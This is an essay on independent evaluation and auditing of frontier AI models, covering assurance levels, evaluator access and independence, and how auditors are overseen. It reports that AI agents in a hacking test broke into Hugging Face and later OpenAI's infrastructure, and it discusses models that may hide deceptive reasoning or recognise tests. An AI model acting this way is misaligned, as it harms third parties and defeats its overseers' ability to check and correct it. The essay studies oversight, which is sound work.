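Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model's safeguards have a serious flaw. An evaluator finds no flaw using a test that detects such flaws 90 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance of a flaw falls to about 4 per cent. But suppose there is also a 20 per cent chance that customers get a different version of the safeguards, for which the chance of a flaw is still 30 per cent because the test gives no information about it. For customers, the chance of a flaw is then about 9 per cent. A perfect test would cut this only to 6 per cent, while confirming that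 customers get the tested version would cut it to about 4 per cent.

### What limits the conclusion

A finding can be right about the part examined but misleading about the company, a problem of scope that *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "abstraction error". The paper describes four ways this can happen. A company may have a well-controlled public model and a riskier internal one. It may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat helps to carry them out as an agent. And a company may protect its public product well but leave the model's weights (the files that contain it) exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without any safeguards.

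Access determines how thoroughly evaluators can examine a model within that scope. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's inner workings, and white-box access lets them inspect the whole model. Black-box testing can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but it gives much weaker evidence that the model can't, especially if the model may be hiding its abilities.

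Evaluators also rely on what the developer tells them, such as how it trained the model. They can check some of this by interviewing staff separately, comparing internal documents with public ones, or looking for statistical signs that the released model is the one they tested. If a company refuses access without a good reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

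Evaluators rarely get enough time to do all of this. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four, and narrowed its assessment to fit the time. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

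Evaluators' competence is harder for a reader to judge than the number of days they spent. The results of expert attacks depend on the attackers' skill, and few organisations have specialists in biology, hacking and corporate governance. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore expects lead auditors to hire subcontractors. The science of evaluation is also immature, which limits even good specialists. Anka Reuel, an evaluation researcher at Stanford and one of the paper's authors, told NPR that results become less accurate as evaluators move from single models to complete systems and groups of agents.

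The last two determinants are the evaluator's independence, meaning whether anyone can put pressure on it, and its freedom to publish. A private report can still lead a developer to fix a problem, but it gives the public no assurance. A partly censored report can be worse than no published report if the developer removes the caveats and leaves the favourable conclusion.

A strong result on one determinant does not make up for a weak one on another. Six months of access would not help much if the evaluator could examine only the company's safest product.

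### The four AI Assurance Levels

Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance so that readers know how far to rely on their work. Even so, the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, which auditors don't promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the limits of AI audits equally explicit.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors get and do | Problems they should find | Deception they could miss |
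|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs and decision records; interviews across the company; repeats of some company tests | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Long-running concealment; secret training runs; undisclosed systems |
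| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything; records of computing power | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

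The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, auditors look for errors and assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they also look for deception, and someone other than the company must pay them. AAL-4 is for readers who trust the company very little. The paper's example is the United States and China checking that each other's developers keep to an agreement.

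The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Its January 2026 forecast was that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, given investment, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027. There is no clear public sign that anyone has since completed an AAL-2 audit. METR's review of Anthropic's research pace in autumn 2026 came closer in some respects, but it covered only one question.

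Money is part of the explanation. CAISI's entire annual budget of $10 million would pay for ten AAL-2 audits at most.

### One evaluation at each level

Suppose a developer claims that none of its systems will give anyone serious help with making a biological weapon. The claim is false for three reasons. Some customers get a weaker filter at busy times because of an oversight. A business partner runs a copy of the model with no filter, and managers have left that copy off the list of systems they give to auditors. A small team has secretly trained another unfiltered model and falsified the computing records to hide it.

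At AAL-1, four specialists spend three weeks attacking the main product but don't get past its filter or find any of the three problems. The strongest conclusion they can justify is "In three weeks, we found no way past the filter on the version the company gave us. We relied on the company's statement that customers get the same version."

At AAL-2, the auditors have four months. They compare the system they tested with the one customers use, find that the customers' version has a weaker filter, and ask the company to replace it. They could then write: "In the products we examined, customers now get the filter we tested, and we found no way past it. We did not search for products the company had not disclosed."

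AAL-3 auditors can read internal messages and follow up any reference to an unfamiliar system, which leads them to the partner's copy. Once the company has shut that copy down, the auditors could write: "We have examined every system and major training run in the company's records, and found none that gives this kind of help. This assumes that the records are genuine."

Only an AAL-4 audit would be likely to expose the falsified records, because the auditors would compare them with tamper-evident logs from the chips. After the company had deleted the secret model, the auditors could conclude, "We found no system that gives this kind of help, and we would expect to have found one even if the company had tried to hide it."

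That statement is far stronger than the first, but it still depends on the skill of the people attacking the filter. If they missed a way through, the AAL-4 report would be wrong too. Higher levels mainly make it more likely that auditors have examined the right systems. How often their tests detect flaws in those systems is a separate question, and planting flaws could help to answer it.

### Third-party assessment in practice

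Few assessments reach even the first level. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as ordinary users. They mainly tested what models could do and, increasingly, how models tended to behave. Few looked at a company's safety culture, decision-making or platform-wide protections. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators test them again. System cards left out methods and sometimes didn't name the evaluators. Participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers.

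The paper also found progress, including deeper access for the British and American government institutes and tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. In September 2026 Anthropic went further and announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

Reporting seems to have improved less. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that month that transparency was "quite poor overall". He also co-wrote the paper, so his comment is an update and not independent confirmation.

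### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It asked METR to review the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on 28 October, about ten weeks after the work began.

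Anthropic gave a small METR team the uncensored report, a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, data from earlier tests and a shared channel for questions. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce its abilities in the areas under review. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception. Such penalties could teach it to hide those thoughts. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

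The checklist was useful on that last point. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This was probably an honest mistake, and testing through an ordinary user account would not have revealed it.

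METR agreed that the risk was very low but had three significant disagreements with the report's reasoning. For example, it thought Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad goals without ever writing about them, and might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic assumed. The final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems METR had found in the report.

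METR wanted to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one volunteer when it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, though one person is a very small sample. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. A confidentiality agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR judged that Anthropic's cuts to the public version of its own report were reasonable.

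*Frontier AI Auditing* counts the review among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, but the classification seems fair, since METR relied heavily on what Anthropic told it. Readers can conclude that Anthropic's argument holds up if its factual statements are true. They should not extend that conclusion to newer models, because METR repeatedly gave Opus 4's limited abilities as a reason not to worry about gaps in the evidence, and that reason has weakened with each generation.

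### Six days at OpenAI

In its next major case, METR investigated a past incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research carried out the investigation on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their work in unusual detail.

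The team was originally due to have two days, but after it pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether this was complete, the team chose 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts they came from. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This is a good example of verifying a developer's evidence.

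The other conditions were tighter:

- The team could answer only seven agreed questions, about a period that ended on 13 July. The causes of the behaviour in training, OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes were all out of scope, as was the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.
- It could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.
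- OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30.
- The volume of material forced the team to rely on AI analysts. These made errors that people did not notice for some time, and they were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI suggested one of the seven questions, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question suited OpenAI, because a faulty test would make its models look less to blame. It was also reasonable, since an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets were impossible to break into in the intended way.

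Critics online thought the terms were far too restrictive. They argued that the team was too small, the questions were too narrow, and a report OpenAI could edit should not be called independent. Some said METR should have refused to take part without access to earlier events. Others praised the researchers and blamed OpenAI for claiming credit for an outside investigation while setting its limits.

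METR considered the exercise an "excellent precedent" and thanked OpenAI for sharing so much during a busy period. It said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But METR admitted that it wanted to keep good relations with developers and avoid discouraging them from inviting outsiders in, and that these aims had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive findings.

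The findings about what the agents did are fairly strong, because the team had raw transcripts and checked how complete they were. The report found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, which is much more specific than a report written purely to please OpenAI would have been. But the critics are right about everything outside the seven questions. The investigation gives almost no assurance that OpenAI has fixed the problem, because the team was not allowed to ask about it. METR holds that a full investigation should cover root causes and planned fixes, and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

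The case also fits awkwardly into the assurance levels. The team saw more of the agents' reasoning than an AAL-1 audit requires, but had much less time and a narrower scope. A single level would hide these differences, so evaluators should report each determinant separately even if they also claim a level.

### Who can put pressure on an evaluator

Money is the most familiar source of pressure. Financial auditing failed at the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard, and *Frontier AI Auditing* treats both as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. METR took no payment for its work at OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free model credits. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that free use of models and its work on unreleased ones "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Credits are less corrupting than fees because nobody at METR can take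 them as income, but losing them would make this kind of research much harder.

Accenture has a more direct conflict. Some of its staff evaluate Anthropic from the inside, while another part of the firm has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. The two firms' press releases did not mention the potential conflict. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rely entirely on developers' own tests or on vendors that developers choose, since government institutes also test models.

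Conflicts of interest can also arise when people move between developers and evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to go easy on it, and one who has just left a developer may defend their own past work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods in both directions. In a field this small, these would make qualified evaluators much harder to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for a developer.

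In April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. A published cooling-off rule that applied to everyone would have handled any conflict of interest more fairly.

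Almost every evaluator, however it is funded, relies on voluntary access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Governments can also cut off access, as AISI found in September.

Public funding makes an evaluator less dependent on developers' money but exposes it to political pressure. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that in June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, ordered CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the new executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Officials also reportedly made CAISI remove an announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI continued to test models for the government. A White House spokeswoman said Cairncross was doing excellent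 work to protect Americans and promote innovation.

Several parties objected. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. On 30 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House to allow CAISI to publish its research. That letter, the *CAISI Letter* (2026), also praised the centre's public work on weaknesses in Chinese models. The halt had lasted past the summer by the time Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) appeared in November. A second director had also taken the post and left by then.

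Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through other organisations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that in late October Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre, along with results for about 30 models. This is useful, but a company's benchmark does not replace the government's own assessment of a particular model.

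Some secrecy is legitimate, since a detailed report on a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. The Associated Press notes that some people also argue closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's tests may be as accurate as before, but if officials decide case by case what it may publish, readers can't treat its public findings as a fair sample. For example, the centre might publish reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models but not similar reports on American ones. There is no public evidence of such a bias, but outsiders would struggle to detect one.

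### What cooperation buys

Evaluators who work closely with developers reply that a fully independent outsider would have nothing to examine. No developer would give a hostile critic the models with weakened safeguards that CAISI often receives. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to prompt the correction about the model's training. If OpenAI had not cooperated, the public account of the Hugging Face attack would have come mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face themselves.

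This is a good reason to accept imperfect terms, but not to accept whatever terms are offered. Access is worth having only if the evaluator can publish unwelcome conclusions and describe the limits of what it saw. METR met both conditions in 2025 and largely met them at OpenAI, where its frankness about its own incentives gave critics some of their best material. An evaluator that could not disclose its terms would be lending its reputation to claims that readers could not assess.

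Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they agreed on minimum terms and refused to work below them. AEF-1 is a step in that direction, but SecureBio followed it and still got four days instead of 20, although the standard did make the shortfall public. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. Such a law could secure the time and documents evaluators need, but it might do less to secure the kind of help METR got from the nine OpenAI researchers it spoke to, who had no legal obligation to explain how the data fitted together.

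## Outside review of the evaluator

Better access and more time would help evaluators do good work, but readers would still have to trust that the evaluators are competent. Laboratories, public auditors, nuclear regulators and accounting firms face the same problem, and outsiders assess them through accreditation, peer review or inspection.

### Accreditation, peer review and inspection

| | Accreditation | Peer review | Inspection |
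|---|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes it | Testing laboratories, inspection bodies | Public audit offices, nuclear regulators | Firms that audit companies listed in the United States |
| Who reviews | A national accreditation body, with technical assessors | Staff of similar organisations | Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) |
| What they examine | Staff, equipment, methods and records for each type of test | The organisation's quality system and a sample of its work | Parts of selected audits, and the firm's quality control |
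| How often | Full reassessment at least every five years, with checks in between | Every three years for American government auditors; usually by invitation elsewhere | Every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients; otherwise at least every three years |
| What becomes public | The list of accredited tests; assessors' reports usually stay confidential | The report, for American government auditors; elsewhere the reviewed side has a say | Deficient audits, without the clients' names |
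| What follows a failure | A deadline for corrections, then suspension or withdrawal | Recommendations and often a return visit, but few penalties | Corrections, publication of unresolved criticisms, possible disciplinary action |

Accreditors use the international standards ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies, such as firms that check lifts and boilers. Inspection bodies' conclusions depend more on professional judgement. Accreditation applies to particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to test water for lead can't claim accreditation for arsenic. An AI evaluator might similarly be accredited for automated hacking tests but not for expert attacks on safeguards.

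ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory write its own test methods if it validates them, estimates the uncertainty of its results and keeps records that would let someone else repeat the work. The laboratory also has to monitor its results, partly through proficiency testing. NIST, which houses CAISI, accredits laboratories in other fields, but no AI evaluation body appears to hold accreditation for testing frontier models.

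The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, sets the rules for peer review of American government auditors. Reviewers read the audit organisation's policies, check a selection of its audits and rate it pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. National audit offices worldwide can use a framework called SAI PMF, which scores them from 0 to 4 on about 25 indicators, including legal independence, staff training and audit quality. An office can score itself or ask outsiders to do it.

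The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) organises peer reviews of nuclear regulators through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service. A government asks for a review, and its regulator first assesses itself against the agency's safety standards. Senior regulators from other countries then spend about two weeks interviewing staff and watching inspections. Another team usually visits a few years later to see what has changed. This is probably the easiest of the three mechanisms for government AI institutes to copy because, like nuclear regulators, they are few in number, national and handle secret information.

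Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after Enron's collapse. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget.

### One inspection, from file to published deficiency

In 2025 the PCAOB inspected KPMG, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), inspectors selected 64 audits, mostly of 2024 accounts. The firm has no say in the selection. Inspectors chose 48 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a specialist team picked four more to study topics such as work outsourced to offshore centres.

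One of the 48 was the audit of an industrial company that the PCAOB identifies only as Issuer A. Some of its contracts combined several promises to the customer. A company that sells a machine with three years of maintenance, for example, has to divide the price between the two, because it earns the maintenance money over those three years. If it assigns too much to the machine, it reports revenue too early.

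PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describes the general steps. Inspectors read the firm's working papers on the areas they have chosen (revenue was one for Issuer A) and interview the staff who did the work. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and look at any further documents. If they still suspect one, they send a written comment form, and the firm can reply before the PCAOB decides whether to include the matter in its report.

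KPMG had not tested any of Issuer A's controls over how it divided the contract prices, or done any work of its own to check the division. The PCAOB therefore put the audit in Part I.A of its report, which is for audits where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence.

The report is dated 21 May 2026 and came out on 13 August, probably more than a year and a half after the end of the financial year KPMG audited. At that pace, an inspection of an AI evaluator would often concern a model that developers had already replaced. The inspection could still be useful if the evaluator was repeating its mistakes on newer models.

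Issuer A's accounts may have been correct. Inspectors see the auditor's records and the company's public statements, but they can't examine the company's books. They can therefore judge whether the auditor had enough evidence, often without learning whether its conclusion was true. A reviewer could assess AISI in the same way, without access to a model. If AISI reported that two experts had spent 80 hours attacking a safeguard, the reviewer would ask for the logs of that work.

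The PCAOB also examines the firm's quality control, but it publishes any criticisms only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within a year. In March 2026, it announced that it had published more of an earlier report because a firm had missed this deadline (PCAOB, 2026). Inspectors can also refer serious matters to the PCAOB's enforcement division or the SEC.

### What a deficiency rate measures

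KPMG had the highest rate of deficient audits in the Big Four, at 13 per cent (eight of 64), according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026). PwC had 9 per cent, and Deloitte and EY had 5 per cent each. The four firms' combined rate fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent. Across all the firms it inspected in 2024, the PCAOB found problems in 39 per cent of audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

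Inspectors deliberately choose audits that are more likely to have problems, so their findings don't show that 8 per cent of all Big Four audits are deficient. Suppose a firm does 500 audits, 100 of them risky, and that a fifth of the risky audits and a twentieth of the ordinary ones are deficient.

| | Risky audits | Ordinary audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All audits | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Deficient | 20 | 20 | 40 (8 per cent) |
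| Inspected | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Deficient among those inspected, on average | 9.6 | 0.8 | 10.4 (16 per cent) |

The inspectors would report a rate twice as high as the true one. If they inspected 32 of each kind the next year, the expected rate would fall to 12.5 per cent even if the firm's work did not change. Inspectors also read only parts of each audit and miss deficiencies in the parts they skip, which lowers the reported rate.

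Random selections avoid the first problem. None of KPMG's 12 random selections in 2025 was deficient, but with so small a sample, up to about 22 per cent of its audits could still have had a deficiency of the kind inspectors detect, by the same arithmetic as for planted flaws. Choosing audits for risk also does not always find more deficiencies. In 2023 inspectors found them in 26 per cent of the KPMG audits they had chosen for risk and 27 per cent of the others they inspected.

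Comparisons between years are also risky, as the PCAOB warns. EY had 18 deficient audits out of 64 in 2024 and three in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, estimates the chance of so large a fall by luck alone at one in 6,000. On the earlier trend, the Big Four's combined deficiency rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent in 2025, but it was 8. He suspects that the PCAOB has become more lenient.

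A fall in findings is as ambiguous for the PCAOB as it is for AISI. The fall from 20 to 8 per cent could mean that the Big Four's work improved, or that it stayed the same and the PCAOB reported only 40 per cent as many deficiencies as before. A third possibility is that the PCAOB selected easier audits to inspect. KPMG's figures are slight evidence against this, because the numbers of risk-based and random selections were the same in both years, but inspectors could have chosen easier cases within the risk-based group.

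Kramer thinks the PCAOB's board may have removed findings after a firm challenged them, though his evidence is circumstantial. Firms can challenge a draft report's findings before the board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version. The four reports all had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 their dates were spread over nine weeks and EY's came last. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members, and it approved a PCAOB budget 9.4 per cent smaller than the year before (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). Kramer also notes that the PCAOB's new chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for EY, and asks whether they recused themselves.

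Kramer admits that he is speculating about a confidential process. Inspectors still found fault with a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they had not stopped looking. But his suspicion is about what happens to findings on the largest firms after inspectors make them. One way to test his suspicion would be to give old and new audit files to a separate team that didn't know which year each file came from.

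### Whether inspection improves audits

The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found other signs of better auditing where the PCAOB could inspect auditors. Some governments, including China's, had refused to allow inspections in their countries, so he compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Lamoreaux found no such differences before inspections began, which makes it less likely that auditors in the two groups of countries simply differed in quality to begin with.

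Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that audit firms issued more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls after inspectors identified more deficiencies in the firms' audits of those controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections of auditors started, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

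None of these studies measures audit quality directly. An auditor that fears inspection may issue more warnings to protect itself, including some its client doesn't deserve. Still, the studies use different measures and find effects in the same direction, so inspection probably improves audits.

The published reports may be less useful to readers. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that clients did not seem to use PCAOB reports to judge the quality of audit firms, although they had paid attention to the earlier peer reviews. Those reviews disclosed weaknesses in quality control and gave an overall opinion, whereas the PCAOB initially withholds such weaknesses and gives no overall opinion.

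There are too few AI evaluators to repeat this research on them. The PCAOB can also discipline firms, and its effect on auditors may depend on that power. An inspector of AISI or METR without that power might achieve less.

### Where peer review fails

American accounting firms used to review one another. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte published a peer review that gave Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, a clean report. Big accounting firms had little reason to be harsh with each other, since the next review might be of their own work. Later that year, Congress gave the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) the job of inspecting auditors of listed companies.

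Colleagues can also be wrong without any such motive. In 2007 an IAEA team reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team judged the regulator effectively independent, although it suggested the law could make this clearer. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, an investigation commissioned by the Japanese parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators. Reviewers who spend two weeks on interviews and documents can find a gap in the law much more easily than a regulator's deference to the industry.

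Peer reviewers usually need an invitation from the body under review, which can influence the scope. They may also share its assumptions. Open internet access was common in cyber tests before July 2026, so a reviewer from another evaluation body might have considered AISI's plan normal. AISI is also one of METR's funders, which further weakens METR's planned review of the incident.

A mixed team would reduce these problems. Someone who investigates laboratory accidents could ask why nobody was watching the network without understanding language models. An AI specialist from a body with no ties to AISI could judge the technical explanations. The team could publish its questions and the answers, and let AISI remove only sensitive details from the answers.

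### Voluntary schemes for AI evaluators

AI evaluation bodies do not currently undergo regular outside review. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has come closest to a common standard with AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. Evaluators can say they follow AEF-1, but no outside body appears to check. The standard also covers the terms of a test in more detail than the evaluator's skill.

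The British government has a broader programme. In September 2025, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* considered three ways to raise quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting whole organisations. The government chose to start with professionals because, as the law firm Wiggin (2025) explains, it thought the market was too young for general requirements for certifying organisations.

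The first step was a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's planned outputs, including a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a study of what information assurance providers need. A year after the roadmap, techUK's *One year on* described all three as work in progress.

The roadmap is mainly for companies that sell assurance on all kinds of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. BCS puts this market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and cites a government estimate that it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. Such growth would bring in many inexperienced providers, so a code and a skills framework would be useful, though less so for AISI, which sells nothing and already attracts specialists fairly easily.

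UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS would check the certifiers, which would check how companies manage their AI. A certificate could show that a company has procedures for assessing risk, but neither check involves testing a frontier model.

### What the state laws require

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the largest frontier developers. The law, SB 315, requires each of these developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance. California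 and New York also regulate frontier developers, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires such an audit.

According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. METR has never had a legal right to such access. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that a summary and a redacted report must then go to the public, the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 30 days.

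The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as one of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' own safety plans, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had complied even if its plan was weak. The developer also chooses the auditor, as listed companies do, but Illinois does not appear to have created a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors' work.

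California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer, sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering. An auditor must avoid interests that would impair its independence and must not punish whistleblowers on its staff. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the official summary of the law.

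An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as their work on it ends.

Registration also differs from accreditation. The summary mentions fees, information that auditors must provide and rules of conduct, but no examination of competence or routine inspections. The state would mainly learn about bad work from complaints, but the auditor and the client are best placed to notice it, and both may prefer to keep quiet.

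Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second bill, SB 813, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it establishes how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

The dates fit together poorly, because the first Illinois audits could begin a year before California has to open its registry. Neither state can realistically supervise AISI, which belongs to a foreign government, or CAISI, which is federal. The laws may cover METR or a commercial tester if it takes on a qualifying audit, but much of the testing discussed so far would probably fall outside them.

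### Proposals for supervising auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes much further than any of these laws. It proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have to approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would have several tiers, with endorsements for specialities. The paper also recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public studies of how good the audits are.

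Revoking an auditor's accreditation would hurt it only if the law or its customers required accreditation. At present, an auditor that lost accreditation could keep working for any developer willing to hire it. Illinois could make revocation something of a deterrent by accepting only accredited auditors for its annual audits.

Funding from AI companies would be the weakest part of the scheme, because a company could stop paying after an unwelcome finding. The PCAOB avoids this by charging a compulsory fee, which will raise $306 million in 2026 from listed companies and stockbrokers. But as Kramer's suspicions suggest, a compulsory fee does not protect an inspector from the officials who approve its budget and choose its board. An inspector of AI auditors would also need fixed terms for its leaders and a rule requiring it to publish every change to a draft finding, with the reason.

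An outside inspector of evaluation bodies could be far smaller than the PCAOB. Suppose an evaluation body carries out 20 tests a year, and four of its reports rest on too little evidence. An inspector who picks five reports at random has a 72 per cent chance of including at least one of those four. With so few tests, the inspector could also review all the important ones each year and would not need to choose a sample.

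### Are standards premature?

Setting standards now could force evaluators to keep using bad methods. If a regulator had written the original FrontierMath into a rule in 2025, evaluators might have had to keep using it after Epoch AI found errors in it. Methods for testing agents are even less settled, and the international network's July 2026 guidance leaves them out. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that a system's behaviour can change from month to month, and that an evaluator's access shapes its entire method. Official approval might also make an immature test look more reliable than it is.

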